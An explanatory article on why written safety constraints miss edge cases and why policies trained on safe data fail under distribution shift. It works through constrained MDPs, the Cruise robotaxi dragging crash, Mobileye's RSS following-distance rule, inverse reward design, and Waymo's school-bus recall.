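# Why written safety constraints miss edge cases, and why policies trained on safe data can still act unsafely

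## What a safety constraint is, and what counts as safe data

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, a reward signal scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that the score tends to rise. Engineers apply it to robot arms, vehicles, drones and medical dosing, where a machine can score well on average and still occasionally cause a disaster. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch that deals with this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters during learning, use or both.

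Engineers can try to make a machine behave safely by writing down a condition it must satisfy, called a safety constraint, or by training it on records of safe behaviour. Many projects do both. A constraint fails when it permits something the engineers would have forbidden had they thought of it, and training on safe records fails when the machine meets a situation unlike any in the records.

### States, policies, rewards and costs

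The standard mathematical description is a loop. At each time step the system is in a *state* $s$, which covers everything relevant about the machine and its surroundings. It takes an *action* $a$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on both $s$ and $a$. The *policy* $\pi$, usually a trained neural network, maps what the system observes to the action it takes. Each step has a *reward* $r(s,a)$, which measures how well the step served the task, and a *cost* $c(s,a)$, which measures how badly it violated the safety constraint.

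A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these together. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and the problem it poses is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected total cost is at most $d$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The designers choose $c$ and $d$. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold as the first drawback of the approach, because a poor choice makes the constraint either too permissive or too restrictive.

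Expected total cost is only one way to write a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven. Some limit the expected number of visits to a set of unsafe states, some limit the probability of ever entering that set, and the strictest require every step to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. The probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, because any run that becomes unsafe contains at least one unsafe step. Limiting the expected number therefore also limits the chance of any violation, although a policy can meet a limit on the average and still have rare, severe violations.

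### A delivery robot and its half-metre rule

A delivery robot that drives on pavements and through lobbies might have one safety constraint, which is to stay at least 0.5 m from every detected person. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) write such constraints as $u(s)\le u_{\lim}$, where $u$ is a function of the state. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from any pedestrian. For the delivery robot, $u$ is minus the distance to the nearest detected person, and $u_{\lim}$ is −0.5 m.

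*FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives the usual way to turn the rule into a cost. The designers score each step 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, then add up the scores over a finite run without discounting. The robot's total cost for a delivery is then the number of time steps it spent too close to someone. With $d = 0.01$, the designers tolerate on average one such step per hundred deliveries, and by the inequality above, at most one delivery in a hundred can contain any violation. With $d = 0$, the constraint is the strict rule again.

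*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which a program can evaluate with a formula, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for an accurate formula and engineers have to train a function to check them. The half-metre rule has elements of both. The comparison with 0.5 m is explicit, but the word "detected" makes the rule depend on a person detector, which is usually a trained network with errors of its own.

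Three things now need separate names:

- The **intended safe set** contains every situation that the designers would call safe if they considered each one. Nobody ever writes this set out, because there are far too many situations to consider.
- The **written safe set** contains every situation that the rule, as written, permits.
- The **visited situations** are those the robot actually gets into. They depend on the streets, the people, the weather and also on the policy, since a robot that takes a different route meets different things.

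An **edge case** is a rare situation in which the intended and the written safe set disagree. The disagreement can run in either direction:

| Situation | Designers' judgement | Half-metre rule | Edge case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot passes a pedestrian at 1.2 m, at walking pace | Safe | Permits | No |
| The robot cuts past a detected pedestrian at 0.3 m | Unsafe | Forbids | No |
| A curious passer-by bends over the parked robot to read its label | Safe | Forbids | Yes |
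| The robot passes 0.2 m from a child whom the detector has missed | Unsafe | Permits | Yes |

If the robot backs away from the passer-by or raises an alarm, the company loses a little time. The missed child is the dangerous kind of edge case, and it won't appear in any record of rule violations because the robot didn't break the rule as written. Whether an edge case matters in practice depends on which situations the robot encounters. A gap in the rule harms nobody if the robot never reaches it, but the same gap can become a daily hazard after the company moves the robot to a street with more parked vans and worse sightlines.

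### What makes data safe

Instead of writing a rule, a company can show the robot what to do. A *demonstration* is a recorded run of a task by a human or another controller. For example, a driver steers the robot by remote control for a few weeks, the company keeps the logs, and a learning algorithm fits a policy to them. *Safe data* is training data in which no recorded step violates the safety constraint.

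That definition is weaker than it sounds because it only requires the logs to satisfy the written rule, so the run past the undetected child counts as safe data. Any error in the written safe set carries over into the data, and a policy that copies the data may repeat it.

The definition also covers only the steps that somebody recorded. Held and colleagues note that robots are commonly trained in an isolated place where they cannot break anything important, but that such a place probably contains no people and so does not represent the conditions of a robot that has to work among them. If the delivery robot drives for a thousand hours in a fenced, empty yard, its log counts as safe data because it contains no violations of the half-metre rule. But the log is useless for learning how to pass a pedestrian, because it has no examples of the robot keeping that distance from anyone.

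García and Fernández found the same limit when they reviewed methods that learn from demonstrations. They ask how a learner should act when it explores beyond what the teacher showed and reaches a state with no demonstration. One answer they discuss is to let the learner ask the teacher for advice. A policy without that option will still output some action, because a neural network returns an output for any input, but the training data provides no check on that action.

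This second failure is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those in use. Outside changes can cause it, such as the company sending the robot to a new city. The policy can also cause it by steering the robot to places the human driver never took it.

### Where the two problems got their names

Engineers knew about both problems long before AI safety was a field, but much of the current vocabulary comes from two surveys. García and Fernández (2015) sorted safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the learner optimises, including the constrained criterion, and methods that change how it explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning, three of which apply directly to the delivery robot.

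*Negative side effects* are harms that the designers' objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its path because its reward covers only the task. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and listing every such harm may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues wrote more about objectives than constraints, but a missing penalty and a missing clause in a rule leave the same kind of gap.

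*Safe exploration* concerns harm done while a machine is still learning by trial and error. Amodei and colleagues wrote that hard-coded rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. For example, a robot helicopter can have a hard-coded sequence that takes over from the policy and gains altitude whenever the ground is too close. They doubted that this approach would work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

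*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the data problem *distributional shift*. It warns that a system may perform badly in new conditions while remaining highly confident, as speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did with noisy ones. It also warns that safety checks that rely on trained models can fail without any signal. The half-metre rule is such a check because it relies on a trained person detector.

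*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments, each with a performance function hidden from the agent. It called a problem one of *specification* if the performance function differed from the reward the agent saw, and one of *robustness* if the two were the same but the agent could still fail. This distinction roughly matches the one between written rules that miss edge cases and trained policies that fail under distribution shift.

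### How much harm a shift can allow

A basic inequality connects safety in training with safety in use. Let $U$ be an unsafe event, such as "the robot came too close to someone during this delivery". Then

$$P_{\text{use}}(U)\ \le\ P_{\text{train}}(U)+\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{train}},P_{\text{use}})$$

The last term is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. For any yes-or-no question about a delivery, such as whether it rained or whether the robot came too close to someone, the share of "yes" answers may differ between training and use. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all possible questions. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The inequality follows because "was this delivery unsafe?" is one of the questions, so its difference cannot exceed the largest one. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives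 the general version, for any score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot was unsafe in 0.001 of its training deliveries and the distance is 0.05. The probability of an unsafe delivery in use is then at most 0.051, which is 51 times the rate measured in training. To guarantee a rate no higher than 0.002, the designers would need a distance of 0.001 or less.

This harm is consistent with the bound, but the bound doesn't imply that it will happen. Suppose 95% of deliveries in use are just like those in training and the other 5% go to a hospital unlike anything in the data. The distance is then 0.05. If the policy makes every hospital delivery safely, the overall unsafe rate is 0.00095, slightly lower than in training. If every hospital delivery is unsafe, the rate is 0.05095. The bound is 0.051 in both cases, because the distance measures how much the situations differ, not whether the new ones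 are dangerous for this policy.

Designers can still use a worst case of this kind for planning. Held and colleagues did so with a robot arm whose policy kept changing as it learned. They assumed that every action made more likely by an update might be unsafe, so they added the total increase in those actions' probability to the measured unsafe rate. They then limited the arm's motor torque so that this predicted rate times the torque stayed within a damage budget. In a test, a real robot swirled a cup full of almonds for about eight minutes. Over five repeats, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds, compared with 18.2 without the torque limits.

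The distance is much harder to estimate for a robot in a new city. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that estimating it requires searching for the largest difference over all possible events, and before launch there may be no data from the new city to search. The bound also becomes uninformative when the shift is large. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a grid world where the training obstacles cluster around the centre of the map and the test obstacles cluster towards its edge. As the clustering sharpens, the two distributions stop overlapping, the distance reaches 1, and the inequality guarantees only that a probability is at most 1.

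The inequality above compares whole deliveries, including their outcomes, so designers who compare only camera images need another term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the best-known result of this type, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which limits the error in use by the sum of three parts: the error in training, the difference between the two sets of inputs, and a term for whether any single rule could do well in both places. Suppose yellow hatching on the floor marks a robot lane in one building and the exit of a busy lift in another, and the training building has no hatching. The same training data fit both buildings, but the right behaviour differs, so no method that learns from those data alone can guarantee a low error in both. Many methods assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same after the shift, an assumption that Amodei and colleagues called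 very strong and untestable.

Experiments can measure how much of the permitted harm actually occurs. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms for constrained problems on simulated diabetes patients, with policies that recommend insulin doses and meals. For each type of diabetes and each age group, they trained on a single patient in one-day episodes, then ran the policies for seven simulated days on patients absent from training. The targets were to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and to keep a clinical risk index below 5. One algorithm did badly everywhere. The other seven met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new patients, whose time in the healthy range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower.

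## Why a written constraint leaves situations out

The delivery robot obeyed its half-metre rule when it passed the undetected child. A better detector would help, but a written rule depends on other assumptions too. Its numbers may suit a dry road but not an icy one, and the people who wrote it had particular places in mind.

### A rule that acts on a label

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started driving again with her underneath.

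The rule behind that second movement appears in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company sent to the US road safety regulator a month later. After any collision, the software's Collision Detection Subsystem decided whether the car should pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The rule is reasonable on paper, because a car with a scraped door shouldn't block traffic and one that has just hit a pedestrian head-on shouldn't move.

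Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence of events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The times below are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. The robotaxi is tracking her and keeps accelerating. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph. |
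| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, then picks her up only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. |
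| 5.8 | The software reacts to wheel slip, which her legs are causing, and begins to slow the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet. Human assistants in a remote centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

The label was wrong partly because the car's own body hid the woman from its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. The software diagnosed the impact from what it had been tracking just before, and by then it had mostly lost track of her. A map error also contributed. According to Cruise's summary of the engineering investigation, the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover would have taken it. The investigators found no ordinary hardware or software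 fault.

The rule worked as written. The car's action was $R(L(o))$, where $o$ is what the sensors recorded, $L$ turns it into a label such as "side impact", and $R$ turns the label into a response. An engineer could have reviewed all of $R$ and found nothing wrong. But the written safe set for pulling over contained every situation that $L$ labelled a side impact, including one with a person under the car.

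A rule of this form also ignores uncertainty. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $D$ the harm of pulling over if someone is, and $B$ the harm of blocking traffic by staying put. Staying put is better whenever $pD > B$, or $p > B/D$. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay put once $p$ passes 1 in 10,000. If a person is trapped under the car in one of every thousand cases labeled "side impact", a rule that relies on the label accepts ten times that risk, even though the label seems very accurate.

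Cruise estimated that a crash like this could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled all 950 copies of the software and changed the subsystem so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. Koopman thinks the problem involved more than one wrong label. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it then lost track of her a few feet away, even though her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. He argues that after a crash the car should not move at all until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, and that a short wait for the remote assistants would have been justified.

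### A rule with numbers in it

A constraint can also fail when every label is right. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing about the drivers around it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car never *causes* an accident. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind.

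The worst case for that rule is a leader that brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still speeding up. The follower takes some time to respond and then brakes too. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\alpha\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $\alpha$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car can brake at $b_r$ or more, and the front car brakes at $b_f$ or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

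Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² or less.

- Before it brakes, the follower covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / 12 = 36.75 m to stop.
- The leader stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m.
- The safe gap is 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m.

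Suppose worn brakes or ice limit the follower's braking to 3 m/s². Its braking distance doubles to 73.5 m, and the safe gap becomes 58.75 m. If the software still uses 6 m/s², the car will keep its 22 m gap and comply with the rule as computed. When the leader brakes hard, the follower will hit it at just under 15 m/s, or about 53 km/h, moments after the leader stops.

The algebra is correct. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the RSS rule for driving one behind another do not collide. The proof applies to cars that meet its assumptions, and a car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² doesn't meet them.

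Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined those assumptions one by one. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed one of the three, so the critique came from people who wanted RSS to succeed. Friction limits braking, and it depends on both the tyres and the road. A downhill slope reduces braking further, and so does a bend, where the tyres use some of their grip to turn. Brakes also weaken when they overheat or after the car drives through a puddle. The car in front may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres.

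The safe gap also depends heavily on the difference in grip between the two cars, so average road conditions aren't enough to determine it. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car braking on a cleared tyre track in the snow while the following car, slightly to one side, is on ice. If ice limited both cars in the example to braking at exactly 3 m/s², the formula would require only about 17 m, less than on the dry road. The large gap is necessary when the following car slides and the lead car doesn't.

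They also found situations that the formula doesn't cover. The original proof assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower, in which case the cars are closest either at the start or after both have stopped. If the follower can brake harder, they may be closest partway through. For example, if the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 3 m/s², with everything else as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero because the follower would stop well behind the leader. But the follower gains 0.625 m on the leader during its response time and another 0.625 m before their speeds match, so any initial gap under 1.25 m ends in a crash. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover such cases.

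Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered and rejected values so pessimistic that no real car would ever violate them. If the car ahead might stop instantly, the last term of the formula vanishes and the gap in the example grows from 22 m to 47 m, the same as if the car ahead were already standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends RSS on the same ground. To guarantee that it would never hit the vehicle in front, anywhere in the world, a car would have to assume that vehicle had the strongest brakes in existence, which would be safe but not very useful. RSS therefore uses "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions about other drivers, which engineers can tune to the place where the car will drive.

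Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car then has to determine which values apply. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from the past movements of the vehicles around it. This makes the values more realistic for ordinary driving, but ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops, so past movements may provide little evidence of how hard a driver *can* brake.

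*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to label the road ahead. A fixed table converts the labels into a friction value and a visibility value, which set the limits within which the controller may drive. Unlike measuring friction at the wheels, this method can estimate friction before the car reaches a bad surface. In simulation, the car completed every trial and did better than one with a conventional controller. But the only surface labels are dry, wet and snow. Clear ice can look like a wet road, and if the model labels it wet, the controller will use the wrong friction value. The friction value in the rule depends on a classification, which is the weakness that the Cruise crash exposed.

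### A rule written for another place

Sometimes a constraint fails because the people who wrote it never considered a situation, even though no label or number in it is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains a terrain recogniser on the kinds of ground she expects and writes a reward based on its output. Then the robot comes to a field of lava. The recogniser has no category for lava, so its output and the reward are meaningless there, and the robot may drive straight in.

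A constraint with no clause about lava would have the same gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat what she wrote as evidence of what she wants, rather than as the definition of it, and take into account where she was working when she wrote it.

They call the written reward a proxy and describe it by a list of weights $\tilde w$, one for each feature of the terrain. The true reward has unknown weights $w^*$. Their central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she trained the robot in:

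$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the proxy in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over true rewards, given the proxy.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. The true reward's weight on lava is multiplied by that zero, so it has no effect on how likely Alice was to write the proxy she wrote. Her proxy is therefore no evidence about whether lava is good or bad, and the robot should stay as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

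Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. In a small example, the robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes four steps, one of them through lava, and a detour takes six. The robot considers three possible weights for lava: −10, 0 and +10. If it plans with the average weight, 0, the direct route scores −4 and the detour scores −6, so it goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst weight it considers possible. The direct route then scores −14, so the robot takes the detour.

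They tested this on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. When the robot had a separate feature for each kind of ground, the method reliably avoided lava that a robot following the written reward literally would cross. It also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava feature. It did much worse when the reward was based on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier labeled some lava squares as "target", so the sign that something was new was gone before the robot began to reason about Alice's intentions.

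The remedy depends on several assumptions. The robot must know which environment Alice had in mind, and her proxy must have worked reasonably well there. The robot must also consider the true reward, or something close to it, so it needs features that can express that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably none of the rewards it considers would fit. They also assume that designers make simple, random errors, but real designers may repeat the same mistake. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes that the designer chose a proxy that works well in training, and again uses a reward that is a weighted sum of features fixed in advance.

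A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider is also less useful, because it will avoid good surprises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important. For the delivery robot, the method would require a record of where the company had tested the half-metre rule. If those places had no stairs, the robot could infer nothing from the lack of a clause about stairs, and it should keep off them until somebody answers its question about them.

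### Can anyone finish the list of exceptions?

An obvious response in each case is to add the missing clause, as Cruise did and as Alice could do for lava. AI researchers have long asked whether this process ever ends.

Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can go on adding conditions. In *Circumscription*, the online edition of a 1980 paper, McCarthy (1996) calls this the *qualification problem*. He illustrates it with the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. Someone who hears the puzzle proposes walking to a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak, and after that objection is dealt with, that a sea monster may swallow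 the boat.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible situations. Thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion combinations, too many to check one at a time. But McCarthy's problem would remain even with unlimited time, because nobody can list a condition they haven't thought of. He also doubted that probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before the sea monster occurs to them, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

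John McCarthy's answer was to reason by default. A boat can cross a river unless something is wrong with it, and a program may conjecture that nothing is wrong beyond what its facts imply. If it later learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion. McCarthy called this method circumscription. He cautioned that one may rely on the conjecture in a puzzle, but a person at a real river should treat it as a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

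It matters a great deal whether a safety constraint assumes safety or danger when evidence is missing. Assuming that a boat works unless there is evidence of a problem is useful for crossing a river. Cruise's software did something close to applying the same default after a collision, assuming that the car could move unless there was evidence of a person underneath.

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten. Several of the reasons they list for such gaps fit the cases above. The parties may fail to think of something, as Alice failed to think of lava. Or they may know that something matters but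 have no way to observe or verify it, as with the friction under another car's tyres. Drafting also costs money, so at some point people stop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in a written reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

Contracts mostly work anyway, because people fill the gaps with norms the contract doesn't state. Unlike the robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that a court, an employer or her own conscience would read such a term into it. The robot has no such norms to draw on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need a way for machines to consult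 norms outside their written objective. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances, and the vase no longer matters if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients.

That was a research agenda rather than a method. The vision-language model of Yang and colleagues could be a small step towards it, since a model that has learned from a vast amount of text and images generally associates snow with poor grip. But their system passes only a few fixed labels to the controller, so most of that general knowledge is left out.

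### Hazard analysis, cautious defaults and operating domains

Safety engineers accept that they can't list every situation, but argue that they don't have to. They say a rule can cover an event nobody imagined if its writers start from the harm rather than from the events that lead to it.

In Koopman's account of Cruise, employees described the crash in terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". The sequence of events was strange. A driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi in the next lane, and the robotaxi mistook the person under its wheels for a side impact. But a *hazard analysis* can start from "the car moves while someone is underneath it" and work backwards to what could allow that to happen, without predicting the first collision. A cyclist who falls or a child who crawls after a ball leads to the same hazard, and a rule that forbids moving until the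 car has accounted for everyone nearby covers all these cases. Koopman concludes that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

An industry standard called Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF) gives this work a structure. It covers harm from systems that haven't malfunctioned, which is how the investigators described Cruise's. Koopman and colleagues explain that it divides all scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Engineers try to reduce the known unsafe scenarios and find as many unknown unsafe ones as they can with the effort available. This approach is consistent with McCarthy's point, since it accepts that some unknown scenarios will always remain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a system can become good at the scenarios on a test list without becoming good at anything else.

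Engineers choose cautious defaults for whatever remains unknown. They can also keep the machine away from conditions they haven't analysed. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is a written description of where and when a system may operate, which can cover roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. If the ODD excludes ice, a following-distance rule doesn't need a value for ice.

Koopman and colleagues wanted to avoid using a single worst case for the whole domain, because a car that left a kilometre between itself and the next one on a warm summer day would be useless. They proposed to cut the domain into many small ones and to apply RSS within each. These are some of their safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with braking measured in units of $g$, or 9.8 m/s²:

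| Leader's braking | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | Follower brakes at 0.4–0.5 g | Follower brakes at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 38.4 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 70.3 m | 40.5 m |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 m | 102.2 m | 72.4 m |

The bottom row sets no upper limit on the leader's braking, so its figures assume that the leader stops instantly. A car can keep a 40.5 m gap in good conditions and switch to a larger one when conditions change. If conditions fall outside every domain its engineers defined, the car enters a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

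The proof of safety now holds only if the car has picked the right small domain. If it can't cause a crash of the kind RSS covers while the choice is right, then

$$P(\text{crash})\ \le\ P(\text{wrong domain selected})$$

Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around". They think the uncertainty is easier to handle once it has been moved, because the car can use context that a braking formula leaves out. When the temperature is near freezing, it can assume there is ice on a bridge before any sensor detects it. If a ball rolls into the street, it can slow to a crawl in case a child follows. They also suggest deploying vehicles that start out very cautious in a wide range of conditions, for example by staying below 20 km/h. The vehicles would go faster only where engineers have done the analysis, so a gap in the analysis would mostly make trips slower.

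How much it helps to restrict a car to certain driving conditions depends on whether the car can detect when it leaves them. A restriction can exclude ice and darkness, at least where sensors or weather reports reveal them. Cruise's crash happened at under 20 mph on an ordinary city street, in the kind of traffic the service was meant to handle. No plausible limit on weather or location would have prevented it, short of keeping the car away from pedestrians altogether. Staying still by default might have prevented the dragging, but Koopman suggests that Cruise's design decisions may have been a response to intense public criticism of earlier incidents in which its stranded cars blocked traffic.

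## When constraints conflict, and when a repair does not hold

After the collision in San Francisco, keeping the car still and keeping it out of other people's way were both reasonable aims for Cruise's software. Engineers often write separate rules for aims like these. Each rule can be sound, but the rules conflict when both apply at once and no action satisfies both.

### The school-bus recall

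Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past while the red lights were flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo had designed the cars to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Sometimes, while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software calculated that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

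Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intended to do. The feature that kept cars out of the way already existed. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

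### Why separate tests would pass

The two rules can combine in four ways:

| Bus showing its stop signals? | Software calculates that the car is in the way? | Bus rule | Keep-clear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No demand | No demand |
| Yes | No | Stay | No demand |
| No | Yes | No demand | Move |
| Yes | Yes | Stay | Move |

An engineer can test the bus rule by putting a car near a school bus with flashing lights and checking that the car stays still. She can test the keep-clear rule by having a public bus try to pull out and checking that the car makes room. The car passes both tests, but neither test covers the case in the bottom row.

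Even a test designed for the bottom row could have passed in July, because the engineer controls the bus and its lights, but the software produces the answer in the second column. With the old prediction method, a car waiting at a school bus would fall under the second row and stay where it was. The August release moved some of the same street scenes into the fourth row without any change to the two rules.

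In general, let $A_i(s)$ be the set of actions that rule $i$ allows in state $s$. Each rule may leave at least one action open in every state, and the rules together may still leave none:

$$A_1(s)\neq\varnothing,\quad A_2(s)\neq\varnothing,\quad\text{but}\quad A_1(s)\cap A_2(s)=\varnothing$$

Checking every pair of rules isn't enough either. Suppose the delivery robot from earlier can stop, pass on the left or pass on the right. A person is standing on the left, so the half-metre rule forbids passing there. A rule against driving on the road forbids passing on the right. The robot is in front of a fire exit, where a third rule forbids stopping. The robot has one legal action under any two of these rules, but none under all three.

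The number of possible combinations of rules grows quickly as rules are added. Twenty rules have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. A test scene in which six rules apply covers 15 pairs and 20 triples at once, so it would take at least 13 such scenes to cover every pair and at least 57 to cover every triple. A company with a simulator could run that many with very little work.

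Two rules can agree in nearly every scene where both apply and conflict in a few, so one passed test per pair is weak evidence. The August release also shows that engineers would have to repeat the tests even after changes that don't alter any rule.

### What happened after the fix

Waymo's engineers found the conflict in October while investigating an increase in how often cars passed school buses. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus, and it also made other changes to how the cars behave around buses. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed in December, after all of them had received the update.

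Waymo said it believed the updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to suspend service around school hours, but the company declined.

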